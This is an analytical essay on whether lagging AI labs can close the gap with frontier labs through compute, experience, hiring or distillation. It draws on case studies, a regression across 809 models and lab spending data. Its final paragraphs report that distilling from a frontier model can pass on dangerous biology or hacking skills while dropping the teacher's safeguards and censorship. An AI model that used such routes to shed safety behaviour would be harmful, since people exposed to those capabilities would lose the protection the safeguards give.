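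However skilled the team was, its shortage of chips would have been a serious obstacle to reproducing GPT-3. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team used 96 A100s, each running at 1.17 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the final run alone would have taken more than ten months on that cluster. By the same calculation, the team's actual run, on about 470 billion tokens, took roughly two months.

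The group ran fewer experiments by copying and guessing. It chose a learning rate between those that OpenAI had published for two GPT-3 models. The design called for one shared normalisation step, which keeps the model's internal numbers in a steady range, but a coding mistake gave the model two separate steps. Black and colleagues noticed this too late to restart, but small trials suggested that it made no difference. Stella Biderman, another of the project's leaders, told Cottier that "we took our best guess and probably got a bit lucky". She also said that they weren't starting from scratch, as they had already trained several smaller models, including one with 6 billion weights, and had asked researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for advice.

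Cottier estimated how much time the group gained and lost by relying on other people's publications. Using OpenAI's published settings saved it about a month. The lack of open-source code that it could simply reuse delayed it by about two months, but delayed Meta by only two weeks, which he attributes to Meta's greater resources and talent. These are rough guesses, and the time saved by using OpenAI's settings could be zero. If they are even roughly right, experience made a difference of weeks or months on this project, while the lack of chips stopped it.

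Better methods could have made up for the lack of chips, however. In March 2022, a month after GPT-NeoX-20B came out, DeepMind's Hoffmann and colleagues published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, with a formula for a model's average error on new text:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Here L is the error, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives an error of about 2.00. Cottier found that the model that would reach the same error with the least compute has 15 billion weights and is trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used.

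EleutherAI's 96 chips could have done this in about 108 days. The group would have needed much more text than it had, and two models with the same error can still differ in what they are good at. Even so, EleutherAI was short of chips partly because hardly anyone outside DeepMind yet knew how to match GPT-3 with fewer. The method that used fewer chips could only help a group that wanted to match GPT-3, not one that wanted to replicate it exactly.

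### How good a copy was OPT-175B?

Across 14 tests, OPT-175B scored about 2 percent lower than GPT-3 on average. This just met the somewhat arbitrary 2 percent limit Cottier had set, so he called it a replication. After a reader pointed out that people who had used both models often found OPT-175B much worse, he replied that if he were starting again, he probably wouldn't count it as a success.

*Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023) lists possible reasons. OpenAI had used a classifier to remove low-quality web pages from its training data, and Meta had not. Meta's engineers also changed settings repeatedly during the run, as their logbook shows. They used a 16-bit number format that handles very large values poorly, which may have made training less stable. BLOOM, a model of similar size, came from an open collaboration that Hugging Face started. Its developers switched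 to a better number format but kept an extra normalisation step that they had added to compensate for the old one, and this step may have made the model worse.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by paying to train OPT-175B again with one thing changed. It is therefore unclear whether the model fell short mainly because Meta didn't know an undisclosed method of filtering data, or because it lacked experience and made harmful changes during the run.

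OpenAI had also updated GPT-3, and by 2023 people were comparing OPT-175B with newer versions trained to follow instructions. This was unfair to Meta's original model, although *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* notes that versions of OPT and BLOOM with similar extra training were still much worse than OpenAI's.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, needed far less compute than GPT-3, and the data on known protein structures is public. Since neither chips nor data was much of an obstacle, attempts to match AlphaFold are better evidence about how much know-how matters.

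AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, the main blind test of protein structure prediction, in late 2020. DeepMind described it in outline but did not publish a full paper until the following July. In the meantime, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second, tried to build something similar. According to Epoch AI, the group knew that AlphaFold 2 went straight from a comparison of related protein sequences to a finished structure, and knew roughly what kinds of component did this. It didn't know the exact design, the measure of error the model was trained to reduce, or the training tricks.

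The paper on the group's system, RoseTTAFold, came out the same day as DeepMind's. Epoch reads off average scores of 80.3 percent for RoseTTAFold and 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2 on a measure of how well the predicted shape overlaps the real one.

Epoch also estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute as DeepMind's system, 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP against 3 × 10^21. This comparison is shaky because the lower figure implies a top speed of about 30 trillion operations per second for each of the group's 64 V100 chips, but a V100 can reach 125 trillion when it multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers. If the group used that faster mode just as efficiently, it used more compute than DeepMind. Either way, a university could afford it, so the ten-point gap probably had more to do with know-how than with hardware.

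The details in DeepMind's paper allowed others to close the rest of the gap. DeepMind released code for running AlphaFold 2 but not for training it. Ahdritz and colleagues (2022), in *OpenFold*, wrote their own training code, trained the model from scratch and reported that it was as accurate as the original. Specialists therefore closed most of the gap in seven months using only an outline, and the rest within about another year using the full description.

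DeepMind was more guarded with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit with other molecules, such as drugs. Its May 2024 paper in *Nature* described the method in detail but came without code, and outsiders could use the model only through a website with daily limits. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind released the code that November and made the weights available to academics on request.

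Baidu reported a reproduction of AlphaFold 3 in August. Chai Discovery, a start-up whose founders included a former OpenAI researcher, released Chai-1 in September and reported that it placed 77 percent of drug-like molecules correctly on a standard test, compared with 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues at MIT released *Boltz-1* in November and said that they had used about a quarter of the computing time used for AlphaFold 3. Wohlwend told MIT News that much of the effort went into learning the quirks of the protein data, for which there were no shortcuts. Even so, the project took the team about four months.

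Equal scores may overstate how good all these models are. Škrinjar and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, tested AlphaFold 3 and several of its reproductions on molecules of varying similarity to those in the training data. All of them did much worse on the unfamiliar ones. Equal scores on a test full of familiar examples are therefore weak evidence that a follower has matched the leader on the hard cases, which matter most in research.

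### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining its method. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November. Alibaba followed the same month and Google in December. DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8 percent on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for o1, and 71.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.7 percent for o1. The method was simpler than many outsiders had expected. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its existing model, V3, and used a program to check the answers. A version trained only this way improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on the mathematics competition. DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate methods, scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of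 possible steps, and reported that neither worked well enough.

Moonshot AI published *Kimi k1.5* on the same day, with similar results and without either of those methods. Two labs arrived at much the same recipe, which suggests it wasn't hard to find once people knew to look. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would make R1 weaker evidence of independent skill.

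Epoch reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic method behind o1 within about two weeks of its announcement, but Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025. If the rumour is true, release dates make the method look harder to reproduce than it was, at least for a frontier lab.

The release dates make OpenAI's lead look shorter than it was. If OpenAI had the work behind o1 at least ten months before releasing it, as Shlegeris says, then DeepSeek was at least 14 months behind. Once DeepSeek knew there was something to copy, it caught up with o1 in four months, but by then OpenAI had already announced o3, a better model.

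The comparison of compute is less certain. Epoch estimates that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reinforcement learning. The estimate for R1 is firmer, because DeepSeek published the size of V3 and the amount of training data. By the usual rule, 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, most of Epoch's total of 4 × 10^24. DeepSeek later said R1's reinforcement learning cost only $294,000.

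V3 came out about seven months after GPT-4o. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to ten each year, that delay alone would reduce it by a factor of two to four. DeepSeek's engineers may deserve credit for the rest of the saving, but the figure for o1 is so uncertain that it is hard to know how large the rest is.

DeepSeek could build a reasoning model quickly and cheaply because it already had a strong base model and people who had trained it. A lab without these would have had to spend several million dollars on chip time, and probably a year or more on practice, before it could make use of o1's announcement.

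### xAI

xAI is a better test of whether hardware is enough, because it started with money but no models. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. xAI released its first model, Grok-1, that November and reported that it scored 73 percent on a broad test of knowledge, above GPT-3.5 but well below GPT-4's 86 percent. Grok-2, released in August 2024, scored about as well as the leading models of that spring.

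By then xAI was filling a former factory in Memphis with chips. It says it installed the first 100,000 in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. xAI trained Grok 3 there with what it said was ten times as much compute as before. When Grok 3 came out in February 2025, an early version took first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models' answers. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first on its index, though OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it within about a month.

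xAI thus went from nothing to the frontier in roughly two years. That is hard to square with the idea that a leader's experience takes many years to acquire. Epoch thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, which is what one would expect of a company that made up for weaker methods with more chips.

But xAI had experienced people from the start. Its founding team of twelve included people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, among them Greg Yang, who had helped work out how to carry learning rates over from small models to large ones. The case shows that a dozen experienced people with enough money can build a frontier lab quickly. Nobody has tried this with 100,000 chips and a team that has never trained a large model, so we can't say how much longer it would take.

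### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse

Meta fell behind despite having both chips and experience. It had trained OPT-175B and three generations of Llama. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was close to the best models available. That October, Zuckerberg said Meta was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s.

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of them, Maverick, appeared to rank second on Chatbot Arena, but Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked about thirtieth when the site tested it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta also never released Behemoth, a much larger model, and outsiders know about this failure only because Meta had announced the model in advance.

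This is strong evidence that hardware isn't enough. It also counts against the view that experience protects a leader, because Meta's staff had plenty of it, though some of them had left and what the rest knew may have been out of date. The Llama 4 models didn't reason at length before answering, although o1 had been out for nearly seven months and DeepSeek had published its method in January.

Zuckerberg responded by paying for experienced people. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new lab. A memo at the end of that month listed eleven other recruits, most of them from OpenAI. They included Jack Rae, who had led the work on Gopher at DeepMind, and people who had worked on o1. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing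 bonuses of $100 million.

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after it opened. Meta said that its new methods could match Maverick's ability with less than a tenth of the compute. This compares two teams at the same company, but more than the team had changed. A year had passed since Llama 4, and Epoch expects the whole field to achieve about a tenfold reduction in compute in a year. The new team also had more hardware than the old one, because Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025. The recruits probably helped, since Meta had been losing ground and then began to recover it, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

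Muse Spark was a large improvement on Llama 4 but still trailed the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg's claim for Muse Wonder in October implies he didn't think Spark had reached the frontier. If that claim is right, Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, needed about 15 months to catch up after it began hiring its rivals' staff, and it started with more chips and experience than almost any other follower would have.

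## How far computing power can replace know-how

It is hard to tell from case studies how much of Meta's 15 months, or xAI's 23, was spent acquiring know-how, because the labs with the most chips usually have the most experienced staff too. With data on enough models, researchers can compare labs that used similar amounts of compute and see whose models did better. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes this comparison for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. "Secret sauce" here means whatever lets one developer consistently get more out of the same compute than another.

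### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues took most of their data from a public leaderboard that Hugging Face maintained. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and adjusted it so that zero means no better than guessing. They estimated training compute with the usual rule of six times weights times tokens. Then they fitted this equation:

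log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

- The log-odds of a score y are ln(y ÷ (1 − y)). A score of 50 percent gives 0, 30 percent gives −0.85 and 85 percent gives 1.73. A straight line through raw scores would eventually predict results above 100 percent, but log-odds have no upper limit.
- log₁₀(compute) goes up by one whenever compute goes up tenfold, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.
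- The period term is the same for all models released in the same nine to twelve months. It stands for improvements that reached everybody.
- The developer term is the same for all of a company's models. It shows how much better they score than the models of small developers, given their compute and release date.
- The remainder is whatever the other terms don't explain about an individual model.

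A developer term can be converted into an amount of compute. Microsoft's is 1.41, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so a small developer would have needed 1.41 ÷ 0.79 = 1.78 tenfold increases to equal Microsoft's result. That is 10^1.78, or about 60, times as much compute, which is called a compute factor of 60. If a small developer's model scores 30 percent, its log-odds are −0.85. Adding Microsoft's 1.41 gives 0.56, or a score of about 64 percent.

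The table gives the compute factors for all ten major developers. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors, with the 0.79 taken as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater.

| Developer | Developer term | Compute factor | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 60 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
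| OpenAI | 0.81 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Google | 0.63 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The estimates are most precise for Nvidia and Microsoft, which were not leading the field. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the data are consistent with an enormous advantage over small developers or with none. So the table is good evidence that some companies train more efficiently than others, but it is almost no help in judging the labs whose leads people worry about.

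Models from the same company also differ a lot. After removing the average differences between companies and periods, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, a bigger gap than most of those between companies. This suggests that a company's know-how doesn't give all its models the same advantage. Some of the spread is probably deliberate, because developers tune some models for purposes that a general test doesn't measure.

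In their headline result, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. By their figures, GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute, which alone would add 2.9, more than the actual increase. Shared progress adds 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta adds 0.3. The remainder subtracts 1.3 because, relative to their compute, GPT-4.5 did poorly by OpenAI's standards and Llama 2 70B did well by Meta's.

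Know-how mattered more for making small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold, and shared progress and differences between companies contributed about equally to the fall. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to compute. They find that proprietary techniques mostly help companies fit existing abilities into smaller, cheaper models.

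### How firm is the frontier result?

The 80 to 90 percent figure depends partly on the choice of baseline, because compute has no natural zero on a logarithmic scale. The published coefficients reproduce the reported shares, 77 percent for Llama 2 and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, if the baseline is about 10^18 FLOP, a tiny training run. With a baseline of 10^22 FLOP, the shares would be 52 and 81 percent. Comparing the two models directly is safer because it doesn't require a baseline.

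But that change depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 took, which OpenAI has never disclosed. Mertens and colleagues used the website Life Architect's estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and say that such estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, that comes to between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or between a thirtieth and a seventh of the Life Architect figure. Compute would then still add most of the 2.5, between 1.7 and 2.3.

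Extra compute may also help large models less. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation only to the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. Using 0.47 and Epoch's figures for GPT-4.5, compute explains only 1.0 to 1.3 of the 2.5 improvement in log-odds. That range may be too low, because errors in the compute estimates shrink the fitted effect of compute. Compute's share of the improvement could therefore be anywhere from two fifths to nine tenths.

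To avoid the guesswork, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the Life Architect estimates. This makes DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2 percent, the best model in the last period. They report that compute adds 1.5 to the log-odds and remains the main source of progress. The published table contains an error, because its four contributions sum to 1.2 but its printed total is 2.5, and the two scores actually differ by 1.8.

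A bigger problem is that Mertens and colleagues overstate V3's compute. They put it at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the usual rule gives for all of V3's 671 billion weights. But V3 uses only 37 billion of them on each token, so the true figure is about 3.3 × 10^24, an eighteenth as much. That is only about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At 0.79 for each tenfold increase, this difference accounts for 0.5 of the 1.8 improvement, or about a quarter, in the check that was meant to confirm the importance of compute. This correction is rough, because a proper one would recalculate the compute of every model of this type and fit the equation again. The overstatement also means that DeepSeek's compute factor, the lowest of the ten, is probably much too low.

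The analysis barely covers reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added the models back, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

The data also end before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI concentrated on post-training. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion a year to a projected $9 billion. OpenAI seems to have made a better model with a smaller final run and more experiments. In an equation that includes only final-run compute, that improvement would appear as know-how.

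Llama 3.1 405B is better evidence for the importance of compute, because Meta published the details. Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and mostly conventional methods, and it came close to the best closed models of mid-2024. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, GPT-4o, took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If OpenAI had had secret methods that made its compute ten times as effective, Meta's model should have been much further behind. This suggests that the leading labs' secrets gave them little advantage. However, Meta's staff had already trained several generations of large models, so the case is weak evidence of how an inexperienced team would have done with the same chips.

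### What the developer term measures

Mertens and colleagues say that a company's advantage could come from its fine-tuning methods, its datasets, its engineers' skill or the stronger models it learns from. Some of these protect a lead better than others, but the regression can't separate their effects because it only shows that one company's models score better than another's.

Distillation probably explains much of the two highest compute factors. Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached 15 percent with less compute than any other major developer's model. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model it had already trained, then training the smaller version on the larger one's outputs. The 10^21.4 FLOP that Mertens and colleagues count for Minitron is far too little to include training the larger model. Microsoft's small Phi models learned partly from text that OpenAI's models had written. A compute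 factor of 60 may therefore be due in large part to compute that another developer used to train its own models.

The developer term is also an average over two and a half years, and a company's know-how can change in that time. Few people would say that Meta's know-how was equally good for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. When one lab invents something and its rivals learn it within a year, the period term captures most of the benefit. The developer term mostly captures advantages that lasted the whole time, so it would miss a series of six-month leads, even if they kept a lab permanently ahead.

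The period term, which measures shared progress, also has problems. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between their first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold. But the term barely changes between the second period (0.70) and the third (0.69), which would mean that the field made no progress in efficiency during much of 2024. That is hard to believe, so the division between shared progress, company advantages and compute must be approximate.

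A smaller comparison suggests that a lab's advantage can last. In the forum exchange *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, one participant noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, did better than two families of open models from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras. The participant didn't think the open models' developers had made any simple mistakes. If that is right, DeepMind had an advantage that two years of public research had not removed. This advantage may have come from its training data as easily as from its staff's experience. Pythia's developers also cared more about studying how models learn than about getting high scores, which may explain part of the gap.

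### What $8 million of mistakes buys

In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier examined how far money can replace experience by considering two developers who each wanted to replicate GPT-3 in 2022.

He estimated that a developer with about $2 million to spend on compute would need people and hardware that only the top three to seven AI labs had. With about $10 million, the developer would need only about four people who between them had two years of full-time experience training language models with at least a billion weights.

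A larger budget helps because it leaves room for mistakes. The final run for OPT-175B cost $1.7 million, so a team with $2 million has about $300,000 left for everything else. It has to keep its chips busy, choose good settings with hardly any trials, and avoid a serious failure. A team with $10 million has more than $8 million left, enough to repeat the whole run several times and learn from failed attempts.

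On these estimates, a merely competent team needs about five times as much compute as an elite one, which is well within the range of the compute factors in the table above. But five is a rough guess, because Cottier gave wide ranges for both budgets: $0.5 million to $5 million for the smaller and $3 million to $30 million for the larger. The smaller budget also assumes that the developer owns its cluster, which makes each hour of computing cheaper, so part of the fivefold difference comes from the higher price of renting chips.

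Extra compute doesn't remove the need for experience. The richer developer Cottier describes still needs people who have trained large models before, and he gave no budget at which complete beginners could do the job. EleutherAI's volunteers had trained smaller models before they attempted GPT-NeoX-20B. More compute can reduce what a team must already know, but probably never to nothing, since somebody has to recognise that a training run has failed.

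### How much labs spend on experiments

If a follower can gain experience by spending on trials and failed runs, that spending should appear in its accounts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The table lists the three companies' figures alongside Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B. The last column shows each developer's spending on other research compute per dollar spent on final runs.

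| Developer and project or period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Other compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-3 | $49 million | 24% | $3.10 |
| Meta, OPT-175B | $6 million | 28% | $2.50 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Zhipu AI, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

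Besides experiments, "other compute" includes generating training data and training models that a company never releases. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Chips probably sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so experiments likely account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending. OpenAI's $5 billion figure is based on press reports of investor documents and on Epoch AI's assumption about how the company spreads its research costs over several years.

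Denain and Wu point out that followers ought to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Zhipu doesn't. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo's final runs, it falls to about 12 percent, close to Zhipu's, though this is a low estimate because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo.

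Denain and Wu have data on three companies, with wide error bars, and don't claim to have tested the prediction properly. Zhipu may spend so much on other compute because a lab that knows which method works still has to make it work on its own data and chips. Or it may do so only because Zhipu is trying to invent things too.

The leaders' budgets have since grown very fast. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. That $5.9 billion works out to about $230 million a week, slightly more than Zhipu spent on research compute in the whole year shown in the table. Some of it paid for Anthropic's staff to use Claude for ordinary work, but even if that were half, Anthropic could run experiments on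 a scale that no follower like Zhipu could approach.

### Why a tenfold gap may be worse than it looks

Epoch AI has asked whether a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can compete at the frontier. It considers three ways to make up the difference: inventing better methods faster than the leader, copying the leader's methods, and training on the outputs of the leader's models. Only inventing faster could put the follower ahead, and Epoch doubts that labs short of compute do this. The transformer, scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with compute) and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of chips.

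Epoch makes a rough economic argument that copying also falls short. One study of other industries found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. Epoch admits that market value isn't directly comparable with compute, but takes this as a sign that knowledge from rivals helps without coming close to replacing a tenfold difference in resources. It thinks training on a leader's outputs could narrow the gap by a factor of several, though probably not by a factor of ten.

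Mertens and colleagues' main estimate is that having a tenth of the compute lowers the log-odds of a model's score by 0.79. If the leader's model scores 85 percent, a follower's otherwise similar model would score about 72 percent. To close that gap through know-how alone, the follower would need a compute factor ten times the leader's. Some pairs of developers in the regression do differ by that much, but the largest factors belong to companies that trained small models with the help of bigger ones, and no developer has reached the frontier that way.

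These calculations treat compute and know-how as separate, and they probably aren't. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in experiment compute doubles a lab's compute factor. If a leader has ten times the follower's compute and both labs divide it the same way between experiments and the final run, the leader's final run is ten times as large and gets twice as much out of each FLOP. The follower then faces an effective gap of twentyfold. Nobody has measured the true effect, which could be much more or less than a doubling.

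Part of what the regression attributes to compute may come from know-how that the labs acquired by experimenting. A lab that can afford a larger final run can usually afford more experiments too. Mertens and colleagues had data only on final runs, so some of the benefit of the experiments would appear in their equation as a benefit of larger final runs. The developer term removes the average difference between companies, but it can't account for OpenAI's experiments and final runs both growing between 2022 and 2025.

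Experiments are of little use without people who can choose them well, which is another reason computing power and know-how are hard to separate. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can easily make up for less of the other, and complements if each is worth little without the other. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the simplest economic models of research because they treat researchers as easy substitutes for one another. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

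Tadepalli adds that experiment compute could strongly complement researchers' work, citing Whitfill and Wu (2025). Whitfill and Wu's evidence, from four AI companies, is mixed. Compute and researchers look like substitutes under one set of assumptions, but like complements if experiments have to grow along with frontier models. The second set seems closer to what a follower faces at the frontier, since some faults appear only at full scale. If it is right, a follower can't make up for a shortage of chips by hiring more and more researchers, and extra chips won't help much if nobody knows what to try.

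Computing power and know-how remain partly separate barriers, because a follower can hire people who learned from another lab's experiments. A recruit who remembers which ideas failed at a leading lab brings results that took perhaps millions of dollars of computing to produce, and the follower gets them for a salary. Anthropic's founders could not have started so quickly if they had had to learn everything from their own company's experiments.

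Among the leading American labs, compute is similar enough that know-how determines who is ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's new lab 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. OpenAI had almost three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, but by the main estimate above, that would raise a score only from 80 to 85 percent.

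Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute, yet its Fable 5.2 narrowly led the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026. The labs' shares of compute may have changed during the year, and OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve customers in 2025. Even so, the order of the top few models would be hard to explain by compute alone.

### Data that would separate them

To do better than Mertens and colleagues, a researcher would need to know how much compute each lab spends on experiments, final pretraining runs and reinforcement learning, and how many weights each model uses per token. Less of this is public than it used to be. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. Filings for share sales help a little, but Tom's Hardware reports that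 Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

Even complete accounts wouldn't be enough, because compute and experience usually grow together. The most useful cases are those where only one changes. Meta's 2025 recruitment drive might have been one if Meta hadn't also been buying huge numbers of chips. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips may be a better case, because it could sharply reduce some Chinese labs' compute within months while leaving their staff in place. If those labs go on getting as much from each FLOP as before, their know-how doesn't depend on a constant supply of new experiments. If their efficiency falls behind that of labs with more chips, the shortage is limiting their know-how as well as their compute.

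An experiment could also measure the value of tacit knowledge directly, as the extra compute that teams need without it. Several teams would receive the same chips, data and written recipe, but only some would include a person who has trained such a model before. Each team would train a model to a fixed score, and its failed runs would count toward the compute it used. For a model with a few billion weights, each team would need a few hundred chips for several weeks, which a government or a large company could afford. The experiment would provide little evidence about the largest runs, where experience is likely to matter most and where nobody will pay for a second team's failed runs.

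## Learning from a leader's model instead of its staff

A follower can benefit from a leader's experiments without hiring the people who ran them. The leader's model reflects the experiments that succeeded, so a follower that trains its own model on that model's answers, a method called distillation, gets some of the results of the leader's experience without acquiring the experience.

Strictly, distillation means training a student model to match all the probabilities a teacher model gives to possible next tokens. Customers of a closed model normally see only the finished text, so followers train on that. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on finished text, but nearly everyone uses it.

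### From question to training example

A follower that wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs first has to choose what to ask the leader's model. It might gather 100,000 real bugs from public code, each with a test that a correct fix will pass. The choice matters because the follower's model learns mainly the skills that the questions require, and gains little from bugs it could already fix.

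The follower then sends each bug to the teacher and saves the reply. A reply with worked reasoning is much more useful than just the corrected line of code, because it also includes the wrong guesses, checks and changes of approach that led to the fix.

Next, the follower runs the tests and throws away the replies that fail, along with duplicates and muddled explanations. If the teacher fixes 60 percent of the bugs, this leaves at most 60,000 examples. The student therefore trains only on the teacher's successful answers, which is one reason a student can sometimes beat its teacher at a narrow task.

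Finally, the follower adjusts the student's weights to make each reply more probable. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that a stronger model wrote the text and the student is trained to predict only the reply's tokens.

A lab with no stronger model to learn from would use reinforcement learning, which can take far more computation. Suppose a model fixes a hard bug once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. It must generate about 10 million tokens to produce one success, while a teacher model that can fix the bug may supply a worked solution in 10,000. American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A follower can avoid some of this computation by learning from a leader's model.

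DeepSeek compared the two methods in its R1 paper. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, and the model reached 47 percent on a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model on examples from R1, it reached 72.6 percent.

### What the follower gets and what it doesn't

Followers also use a leader's model in other parts of training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how developers can have a stronger model write new training tasks, remove errors from their data, and grade their own model's answers during reinforcement learning. Grading may come closest to borrowing the leader's judgment, because a program can't check some answers. Only a capable model can tell, for example, whether someone has moved a large codebase to another language without breaking anything. A follower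 that can use such a model can skip some of the work of designing its own checker.

The gains can extend beyond the subjects the follower asked about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes internal research in which distillation from a frontier model helped a student model gain dangerous biology or hacking skills, even when the collected exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic's explanation is that the student learns general reasoning, which improves its performance on almost every task.

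Anthropic says the leader's safeguards do not transfer to models distilled from its own. This is plausible, because a follower that collects only useful answers gives its own model few examples of refusals. Researchers at CTGT similarly found that censorship in Chinese models did not carry over to models distilled from them. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the researchers did not establish why.

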